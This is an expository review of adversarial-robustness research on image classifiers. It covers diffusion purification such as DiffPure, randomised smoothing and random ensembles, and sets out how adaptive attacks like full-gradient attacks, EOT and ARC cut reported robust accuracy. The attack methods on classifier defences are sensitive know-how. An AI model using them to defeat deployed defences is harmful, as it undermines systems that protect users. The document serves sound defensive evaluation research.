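If attacks succeed by pushing images off the data manifold, the most direct defence is to move each image back before classifying it. Diffusion purification attempts this by adding noise to the image and removing it with a diffusion model. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known purifier, DiffPure, and reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) later measured 42.75%. When *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) gave the attacker the random draws of a similar purifier, robust accuracy fell to 23.7%.

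Earlier purifiers used other generative models. PixelDefend, for example, used one that predicts an image pixel by pixel, and Defense-GAN used one that learns by competing with a second network. Nie and colleagues report that PixelDefend had a robust accuracy of 9% on CIFAR-10, and that a purifier based on a variational autoencoder had 0% on celebrity faces.

### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure first mixes the incoming image $x'$, which may contain an attack, with normal noise:

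$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha}\;x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The defender chooses a diffusion time $t^*$ between 0 and 1, which determines $\alpha$. At $t^* = 0$ the image is unchanged, and at $t^* = 1$ it is almost pure noise. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used $t^* = 0.1$. This makes $\alpha$ about 0.9, equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 to each pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

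The purifier then runs this process backwards in many small steps. The diffusion model contains a network $s_\theta(x,t)$ that estimates the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable most quickly. A step of length $h$ from time $t$ towards 0 is

$$x \leftarrow x + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_t h\,\big(x + 2\,s_\theta(x,t)\big) + \sqrt{\beta_t h}\;z$$

where $\beta_t$ is the rate at which the forward process adds noise at time $t$, and $z$ is fresh normal noise. An ordinary classifier labels the result. Neither network needs to see an attack during training, so the defence isn't designed for any particular norm.

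Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, cite a formula for what a perfect diffusion model would do. Let $\tilde{x}$ be the noisy image rescaled to its original brightness, and let $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$ be the variance of its noise. The purifier then returns the image $\hat{x}$ with a probability proportional to

$$p(\hat{x})\; e^{-\|\hat{x}-\tilde{x}\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $p$ is the density of real images. Since $p$ is zero off the data manifold, the output always lies on it.

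Suppose there are only two real images, $(1,0)$ in class A and $(-1,0)$ in class B, and they are equally common. An attacker who moves $(1,0)$ down increases its squared distance from both points by the same amount, so the relative probabilities that the formula gives them don't change. The attack fails however steeply the classifier's output changes in the vertical direction. Moving the point left makes a return to class B more likely, so on-manifold attacks remain partly effective even against a perfect purifier.

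### Choosing the amount of noise

In this example, a perfect purifier needs no noise to defeat the vertical attack. Real diffusion models do need it, because they learn scores from real images with noise added, and an adversarial image without noise is unlike their training data. Nie and colleagues tried a purifier that used only the scores for noise-free images. Its robust accuracy was 38.54%, compared with 70.64% for DiffPure, and they suggest this was because the inputs were unfamiliar to the model.

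Their main argument for adding noise is that it washes out the perturbation. They prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of clean and adversarial images, a measure of how far apart they are, never increases as the forward process adds noise. But the theorem doesn't establish how far it falls by $t^*$. An attack that uses the full ℓ∞ budget moves a CIFAR-10 image by 1.74, while the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.17, so the attack shifts the noisy copies by about ten standard deviations. Anyone who knew the direction could tell attacked copies from clean ones almost perfectly, so the denoising must do most of the removal of the perturbation.

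A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The bound is the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with $t^*$, so it cannot be used to show that purification brings an image closer to the original. For CIFAR-10 at $t^* = 0.1$, one of those terms is more than seven times the length of the longest perturbation allowed.

Too much noise can change the class. In the two-point example, a perfect purifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ almost always returns an unattacked $(1,0)$ to class A. With $\sigma = 0.5$ it returns the point to class B about 3% of the time, and with $\sigma = 1$ about 22% of the time. Nie and colleagues saw the same trade-off on CIFAR-10. As they added noise, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy peaked at a $t^*$ between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the type of attack, and then fell. Using a stronger attack, Lee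 and Kim later found the peak at about 0.2 (*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, 2023). *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets the noise level separately for each image.

### How better attacks changed the figures

An attacker who knows about the purifier has to compute gradients through all of its denoising steps, and storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues avoided storing them by using the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation. The method is exact in theory, but the numerical solver can introduce errors.

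Lee and Kim instead approximated the purifier with one that takes fewer, larger steps, and computed the gradient through it directly. Under the same PGD attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with theirs. The attack was much stronger even though the shortened purifier's gradient is only approximate. *ADBM* (2024) independently evaluated DiffPure with a larger classifier and reported a robust accuracy of 45.83%.

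Du and colleagues computed the exact gradient by storing only the intermediate images and recalculating everything else when needed. They also scored the purifier on its average output over 50 runs. Scored this way, the purifier had an apparent robust accuracy of 61.57% under an earlier attack, which their own attack lowered to 42.75%.

Kassis and colleagues found errors in the gradient code of previous studies and also objected to how those studies scored defences. Most studies purify each attacked image once and check the label, but an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs only one failure. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had also pointed out this risk in *DiffHammer*. Kassis and colleagues therefore purified each image ten times and counted it as correct only if all ten labels were right. As an alternative, they took the majority vote of the ten.

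The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The smaller and larger classifiers are two sizes of WideResNet, a common image classifier.

| Evaluation | Classifier | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Smaller | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Smaller | One purification | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | Smaller | One purification | 45.69% |
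| Du and colleagues | Smaller | Average of 50 | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Larger | Majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Larger | All ten correct | 17.19% |

The last row uses a much stricter standard than the others. A classifier that mislabelled each image in 1% of purifications, independently each time, would fail this test on about 10% of images. The other recent figures are fairly close, between 39% and 47%.

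On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the drop in robust accuracy came later. Nie and colleagues reported 40.93% with one standard classifier, and Lee and Kim still measured 38.71%. Kassis and colleagues tested a different classifier, for which Nie and colleagues had reported 44.39%, and found 29.69% by majority vote of eight purifications and 12.11% when all eight had to be correct.

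Other purifiers did worse. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. Its reported robust accuracy was about 92%, but the original evaluation had missed the gradients through the guidance. Kassis and colleagues computed them and found a robust accuracy of about 26% by majority vote. Du and colleagues tested a purifier based on an energy-based model, another type of generative model, and measured a robust accuracy of 6% to 8%.

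Kassis and colleagues also replaced the ℓ∞ budget with a limit on how different the image looks, measured by perceptual similarity. Their attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which denoising is less likely to remove. It reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. An adversarially trained network fell to 0.78%, so purification is not unusually vulnerable to this attack. *TARO* (2026) confirms that two standard purifiers have 0% robust accuracy under the attack, but reports that its own purifier is substantially more robust.

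Any of these figures could fall further. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on the web pages that AI agents read. On a sample of 20 pages, running the attack longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 percentage points.

Adversarially trained networks remain well ahead on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy of up to about 75%. When Lee and Kim put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, its robust accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination helped, but they had used the weaker attack. Diffusion models have been more useful as a source of extra training images. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the top models on RobustBench all rely on adversarial training, and synthetic images from diffusion models improve it.

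### The manifold or the randomness

A robust accuracy of 40% is still an improvement on an undefended classifier. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this improvement comes from randomness by giving an attacker different amounts of information about a purifier's random draws. The purifier was a version of DiffPure with a smaller diffusion model.

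| Draws the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| All of them | 16.80% |

The last case could arise if the attacker learned the seed of the random number generator. Liu and colleagues conclude that the purifier relies mainly on randomness and is poor at removing perturbations. Keeping the initial noise secret mattered less than keeping the rest of the randomness secret, although the original account credits the initial noise with washing out the attack.

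Nie and colleagues had already found a sign of this when they measured a robust accuracy of 39.86% for a sampler with no randomness during denoising and 70.64% for the standard one. But Liu and colleagues measured 42.19% and 47.27% for their versions of the two samplers, so much of the earlier gap probably came from the weak attack.

Liu and Wei ran a similar test with PGD. Robust accuracy was 71.9% against an attacker who didn't know the random draws. It fell to 59.3% when the attacker averaged gradients over many draws (EOT), and to 23.7% when the attacker knew the draws. Perturbations made against different fixed draws had a cosine similarity of only 0.08, and the similarity between the EOT perturbation and the one that worked best for a particular draw was 0.17. Liu and Wei regard EOT as a transfer attack because it attacks the average classifier, while the defender uses a single draw.

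The two groups disagree about what this means. Liu and Wei describe the robustness that randomness adds as gradient masking, because adversarial examples exist for every draw and the attacker merely fails to find them. Liu and colleagues argue that the protection is genuine. They had an attacker follow the gradient averaged over 128 possible sets of draws. The loss rose much less than when the attacker targeted one known set, which they take as evidence that no single direction works for every draw.

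However, they built each perturbation in a single step, and a longer search can find perturbations that work against many draws. When Du and colleagues attacked the average output of the same type of purifier, its accuracy fell from 92.94% to 35.29%. For more than half of the images, one perturbation was enough to defeat the average, and the attacker didn't need to know any draws. Keeping the draws secret can protect only the 35% of images that were still classified correctly. Since 17% to 24% survive even when the attacker knows everything, secrecy accounts for perhaps 10 to 20 percentage points.

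The robustness that remains when the attacker knows the random draws must come from the denoising itself. Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the originals, from an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 to 3.64, so the purifier doesn't restore the original image. Distances also increased with other samplers, with other attacks and on ImageNet. The purifier could still return images to the data manifold, for example by changing an image of a cat into a slightly different image of the same cat. Most of the movement depends on the random draws, and purifying one image repeatedly produced outputs that were typically 3.3 from their average.

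With the draws fixed, the purifier pulls nearby inputs together. A set of perturbed images about 1.0 from their centre ended up about 0.24 from it. Liu and Wei explain this with a simple model in which the data follow a normal distribution. If a direction has variance $\sigma_i^2$, one denoising step of size $h$ multiplies a perturbation along it by

$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Suppose the variance is 1 along the manifold and 0.01 off it, and $h$ is 0.005. Ten steps then reduce an off-manifold perturbation to 0.1% of its length and an on-manifold one to 95%. Real diffusion models compress perturbations much less than this, but Liu and Wei's analysis predicts that they also shrink off-manifold perturbations more than on-manifold ones.

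How much the purifier compresses perturbations predicts robustness well. At $t^* = 0.01$, it shrank random perturbations to 55% of their length, and robust accuracy with known draws was 0.1%. At $t^* = 0.15$, it shrank them to 20%, and robust accuracy was 35.3%. Liu and Wei also measured the largest perturbation the classifier could withstand without a purifier, and used this to predict the robustness of three samplers at $t^* = 0.1$. The predictions were 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and the measured values were 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%. The first two predictions may be too high because they are based on how much the purifier compresses random perturbations, while an attacker can look for directions that it compresses less.

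The sampler that skipped the initial noise and only denoised scored 34.9%, compared with 23.7% for the standard purifier, so the initial noise contributed nothing to this part of the robustness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also finds that purifiers rarely restore a classifier's original response and more often smooth the perturbation into a consistent direction.

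Kassis and colleagues reject the manifold explanation more completely. The diffusion model is a neural network with its own weaknesses, and they argue that an attack through the whole purifier makes it produce adversarial images instead of natural ones. Their proof shows that the attack works by changing how the diffusion model behaves, but it doesn't measure how far the outputs are from the data manifold, so an output could still be a natural-looking image of the wrong class.

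The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the manifold explanation. Denoising weakens off-manifold perturbations by a factor of about four, which is too little to protect most images. Liu and colleagues improved the denoising by training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations, which raised DiffPure's robust accuracy under their stronger attack from 48.9% to 55.8%. However, the purifier now has to see attacks during training, which removes some of the method's original appeal.

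### A denoiser inside a smoothed classifier

The same diffusion models can provide a guarantee if the defender uses them as the fixed denoiser in randomised smoothing. Earlier versions of this method needed a denoiser trained specifically for it, but *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used a diffusion model and a classifier that others had already trained.

In the procedure described in *Beyond Classification* (2025), the defender adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image, finds the diffusion time at which $(1-\alpha)/\alpha = \sigma^2$, and multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha}$. The scaled image then has the same form as the diffusion model's training inputs at that time. The model removes the noise, and the classifier's label for the denoised image counts as one vote.

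Here denoising usually takes one step instead of dozens. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that repeated steps are slow and accumulate errors, which can leave the denoised image very different from the clean one. The guarantee holds even if the denoiser doesn't return images to the manifold, but a poor denoiser makes the vote less decisive and the certified radius smaller.

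In 2022, this method set records for certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii up to 2 on ImageNet and up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) purified each noisy image, added a little more noise, and classified the results with a network trained to tolerate such noise. This raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%.

Smoothing and DiffPure both add noise and remove it, but Liu and colleagues explain why only smoothing can offer a guarantee. For any fixed draw of the noise, the loss can still rise steeply in some direction. Averaging over many draws can flatten the loss, but DiffPure normally classifies a single purified image. The noise in DiffPure is also too weak to certify the usual ℓ∞ budget. With a standard deviation of 0.17 and 100,000 copies, smoothing could certify an ℓ2 radius of at most about 0.65, but covering that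 budget requires 1.74.

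## Whether randomness helps against an attacker who expects it

A defender who draws one classifier at random for each query plays a game against an attacker who knows the probabilities but not which classifier was drawn. Suppose two classifiers both label an image correctly, and each can be fooled by a perturbation within the budget, but no such perturbation fools both. Each classifier alone has a robust accuracy of 0% on this image. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker has to guess which one to fool, so the defender classifies the image correctly half the time.

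Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, call this a matching penny configuration, after a game in which two players each secretly choose a side of a coin. They define the matching penny gap $\pi(x,y)$ as the share of classifiers that the attacker can fool separately, minus the largest share that a single perturbation can fool. In the coin-toss example it is $1 - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$. If $R$ is the adversarial risk and $\mu$ is the distribution from which the defender draws a classifier $h$, they prove that

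$$R(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}\big[R(h)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\pi(x,y)\big]$$

A random choice is therefore never worse than the average member. It beats the best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the average member's risk and the best member's. An equal mixture of a network with a risk of 50% and one with a risk of 90% has an average risk of 70%, so the gap has to exceed 20 percentage points for the mixture to beat the better network. If the members' decision boundaries are parallel, the gap is zero, because the perturbation that fools the most robust of the vulnerable members also fools the other vulnerable ones.

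### The cost of fooling every member

Suppose an ensemble has $k$ linear classifiers whose boundaries all lie at distance $m$ from an image, in perpendicular directions. To fool $j$ of them, the attacker has to move the image by $m$ in each of $j$ directions, which takes a perturbation of ℓ2 length $\sqrt{j}\,m$, or $\sqrt{k}\,m$ for the whole ensemble. With $m = 0.1$ and a budget of 0.5, the attacker can fool up to 25 classifiers. If the ensemble has 100, a randomly drawn classifier is still right 75% of the time.

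Real networks' gradients have a component in common, and a step along it moves an image closer to all of their decision boundaries at once. If the networks' weaknesses off the data manifold were random and independent, their directions would be almost perpendicular.

The budget an attacker needs to fool every classifier also depends on the norm. If each classifier relied on a separate set of pixels, the directions that fool them would still be at right angles. But an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by the full amount, so fooling all of them would take no larger a budget than fooling the most robust one.

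Averaging does at least as well as sampling in the ℓ2 example. If the 100 classifiers have gradients of equal length, their average has the same score at the image but a gradient a tenth as long. Its boundary is 1.0 away, so no perturbation of length 0.5 can reach it. With 25 members or fewer, the attacker defeats both defences completely. Sampling's remaining advantage is that it takes less computation.

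### What the theorems prove

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) study two-class problems in which the attacker's score is the adversarial risk minus a penalty. The penalty is $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, times either the share of inputs the attacker alters or the average length of the perturbations. They prove that this game has no Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies, meaning that for any pair of such strategies, at least one side could do better by switching. They also prove that, for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of two classifiers gives the attacker a strictly lower score.

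The second member of the mixture is the defender's best response to the attack on the first. When the attacker incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ for each altered input, the theorem requires the first member's probability to exceed both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. The second member's probability is then less than $\lambda$, so a rational attacker won't alter an input to fool only the second member, because the penalty would exceed the expected gain.

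Standard robustness tests don't penalise the attacker, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$. No probability satisfies the theorem's condition at that value, so the theorem doesn't cover these tests. Pinot and colleagues also assume that both classes have data throughout the input space, which rules out data confined to a thin manifold.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, drop the price and let the attacker randomise too. Let $Q$ be any data distribution that the attacker can produce by moving inputs within the budget. For any bounded, non-negative loss $l$ that meets a mild continuity condition, they prove that

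$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[l(h,x,y)\big] = \max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[l(h,x,y)\big]$$

An attacker who sees the defender's probabilities before choosing an attack therefore does no better than one who must announce a random attack first. So both sides have strategies as close to optimal as they like. The theorem doesn't show that the defender's best strategy must be random.

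Their own example illustrates the difference. Class B lies at 0 on a line, and class A is split equally between −1 and 1. The two classes are equally common, and the attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier answers A only to the left of −½, and the other only to the right of ½. Each has an adversarial risk of 100%, and tossing a coin between them reduces it to 75%. But a classifier that always answers B has a risk of 50%, because it is wrong only on class A.

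Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that something similar holds for every two-class problem. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a random classifier answers A, and let $h^\alpha$ be the deterministic classifier that answers A whenever $h(x) > \alpha$. Then

$$R(h) \ge \int_0^1 R(h^\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

The random classifier's risk is at least the average risk over all thresholds, so at least one threshold does as well or better. In the example, thresholds below ½ give a risk of 100% and the others give 50%, which average to 75%. $h^\alpha$ is a weighted vote of the members for a random ensemble, and a smoothed classifier with an adjustable threshold for a defence that adds noise to the input. However, the vote needs more computation.

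The result fails for three or more classes. Suppose one example from each of three classes sits at a corner of an equilateral triangle with side length 2, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1. The attacker can move any two of the examples to the midpoint between them, but no point is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier must give each midpoint one label, so the attacker can use that midpoint to fool it on the example from the other class. At least two of the three examples are therefore vulnerable, and robust accuracy is at most one third. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels at each midpoint has a robust accuracy of one half.

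In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to analyse discrete data with several classes, and conclude that randomisation can be crucial there.

None of these results about equilibria and thresholds requires the data to lie on a manifold, but the distances between classes determine whether randomness is needed. If every two classes are more than twice the attacker's budget apart, a deterministic classifier can label every attacked input correctly, however many classes there are. Most photographs probably meet this condition, since perturbations of the usual size don't confuse people. Randomness could then help only if training fails to find such a classifier.

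### Random changes to the input

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed randomly resizing each image and padding it with zeros at a random position. An image 299 pixels wide is resized to between 299 and 330 pixels and placed in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. Iterative attacks that assumed one fixed combination had almost no effect on the defended networks. The strongest attack tested used a small group of fixed combinations and lowered one network's accuracy to 32.8%. The defence's designers considered an attack on many more combinations computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues broke the defence by drawing new random combinations during the attack and following the average gradient, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

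Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, attacked this defence and four other random defences again, using only one random draw per step. One draw can be enough because an attack with many steps already averages over the randomness. With suitable step sizes and enough steps, the attacks succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Against random resizing, 200 gradient computations were enough, compared with 30,000 in the earlier attack.

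EOT did help when the defence added a lot of noise. Against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a targeted attack with 1,000 gradient computations succeeded 40.3% of the time when it averaged ten draws per step and 34.8% when it used one.

Gao and colleagues also argue that such defences gain robustness only by making the classifier worse at handling their own randomness. They prove this for two classes on a line, normally distributed with variance 1 and means −1 and 1. The defence adds a random number with mean 1. The table applies their formulas to noise of variance 1 and a perturbation budget of 0.5.

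| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise added, boundary readjusted | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Noise lowers robust accuracy, in the second column of figures, by eight points because it causes errors before any attack. It appears to help in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness. Readjusting the decision boundary and taking a vote recover the lost accuracy and remove the apparent gain.

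Experiments on photographs followed the same pattern. With a defence that applies several random transformations in a row, training the network further on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Gao and colleagues still expect random preprocessing to hinder attackers who know little about the transformations and can make only a few queries.

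*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that defences rarely benefit from randomness unless they include it in a principled way. That same year, Carbone and colleagues called for principled randomisation, but the Bayesian networks they proposed did no better under corrected attacks.

### A better attack on random ensembles

Pinot and colleagues tested their theory with two networks, the first trained adversarially and the second trained on adversarial examples made against the first. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, choosing between the two at random gave a robust accuracy of 55% under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. They computed the expected loss over the two networks exactly, so noisy gradients could not have weakened the attack.

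Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found a different flaw. The gradient of the expected loss is a weighted sum of the members' gradients, so PGD moves in a direction between them and may fool neither member. If two members' boundaries are each 0.4 away in perpendicular directions, fooling both takes a perturbation of 0.57, which exceeds an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. PGD moves 0.5 along the diagonal, which is only 0.35 towards each boundary, so the defence appears to have a robust accuracy of 100%. An attacker who moved straight towards one boundary would cross it and reduce the accuracy to 50%.

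Their attack, ARC, goes through the ensemble's members in order of probability. For each member, it tests a step towards that member's decision boundary and keeps the step if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. For two-class linear classifiers that all label the input correctly, they prove that ARC always finds an adversarial perturbation if one exists, and that PGD on the expected loss may not. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for pairs trained by the method of Pinot and colleagues.

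| Network | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Random pair, PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

Under ARC, every pair was less robust than its first network alone. The defender used the first network about 90% of the time. For ResNet-20, 90% of the first network's 45.7% robustness is 41.1%, almost exactly the pair's robustness under ARC, so the second network apparently contributed nothing. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the odds for this pair, the best choice was to use the first network every time.

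They also tested three networks that an earlier method had trained to have different weaknesses. Each correctly labelled about 87% of the adversarial examples made against the others, which looks like a good matching penny configuration. If no perturbation could fool more than one of the three, choosing at random would keep almost two thirds of the accuracy. Robust accuracy was 43.4% under PGD but 14.9% under ARC, so for most images a single perturbation fooled at least two networks. The attacks used to measure transfer had targeted one network at a time and were not designed to find these shared perturbations.

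### Attackers who try again

The results above assume a single attempt. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, analyse attackers who may resubmit an image, as in the strictest tests of DiffPure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-s)^N$$

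An attack that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Against the coin toss between two classifiers, at least one of five attempts succeeds 97% of the time. This holds whatever the shape of the data. Whether it matters depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Someone trying to upload a banned image may have unlimited attempts, while someone who has altered a road sign may get only one per passing car.

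The defender can make repeated attempts useless by fixing the random numbers once and using them for every query. The classifier is then deterministic, so an input that fails once will fail every time. Lucas and colleagues compared the random and fixed versions of randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10. Against repeated attempts, the random version was less robust than the fixed one, even when each prediction was a vote over 100 noisy copies of the input.

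Fixing the random numbers might make a single attack easier, because the attacker can learn them. Under PGD, however, the fixed and random versions of smoothing were equally robust once they used about five copies, and the two versions of a purifier built on an energy-based model were nearly identical. DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, did lose robustness, with robust accuracy falling from 88% with fresh noise to 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and using three matched the result with fresh noise.

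Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. Later attacks reduced its robust accuracy to around 40%, so these figures depend on a weak attack. The recovery with only three patterns also suggests gradient masking, because an attacker could easily average over all three.

A fixed seed also invalidates smoothing's certificate, which assumes fresh noise that the attacker cannot anticipate. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* offers a way to avoid this problem by taking a vote over fixed draws, and it also derandomises a certification procedure. The number of draws the vote needs depends on the logarithm of the number of possible perturbations. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, that logarithm is about 8,700, because each of the 3,072 values can change in at most 17 ways.

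Deterministic defences are also easier to test. Lucas and colleagues searched grids of points in random slices of one to six dimensions around each image and compared the results with PGD in the same slices. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found every vulnerable image that any method found. On a network with a defence known to mask gradients, PGD found 86% of such images and the grid found 95%. Testers can detect masking from such a gap without designing an attack for the particular defence.

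### Comparison with adversarial training

The most robust network on RobustBench, with about 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, is deterministic. The best random pair in the ARC tests had 48.7%, and DiffPure had about 43%. Randomness accounts for only part of this gap, because the leading networks also train on large numbers of synthetic images. The single networks in the ARC table are a fairer comparison because they have the same architecture as the pairs, and they scored three to five points higher.

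Randomness might still help networks that are already robust. Meunier and colleagues adversarially trained up to four networks together, attacking the whole mixture at each step and adjusting the probability of choosing each network. Their mixtures were just over one percentage point more robust than a single adversarially trained network, with no loss of clean accuracy, but two networks took about four times as long to train and four took about twelve times as long. They tested the mixtures with gradient attacks adapted to random classifiers, not with ARC, which came later. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that switching to ARC lowered the robust accuracy of random pairs by 14 to 20 points at this budget, so a one-point gain could easily disappear.

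Dbouk and Shanbhag have since derived conditions under which random ensembles are useful and proposed a boosting algorithm that trains each new network to improve the existing ensemble. They aim for high robustness with limited computation.
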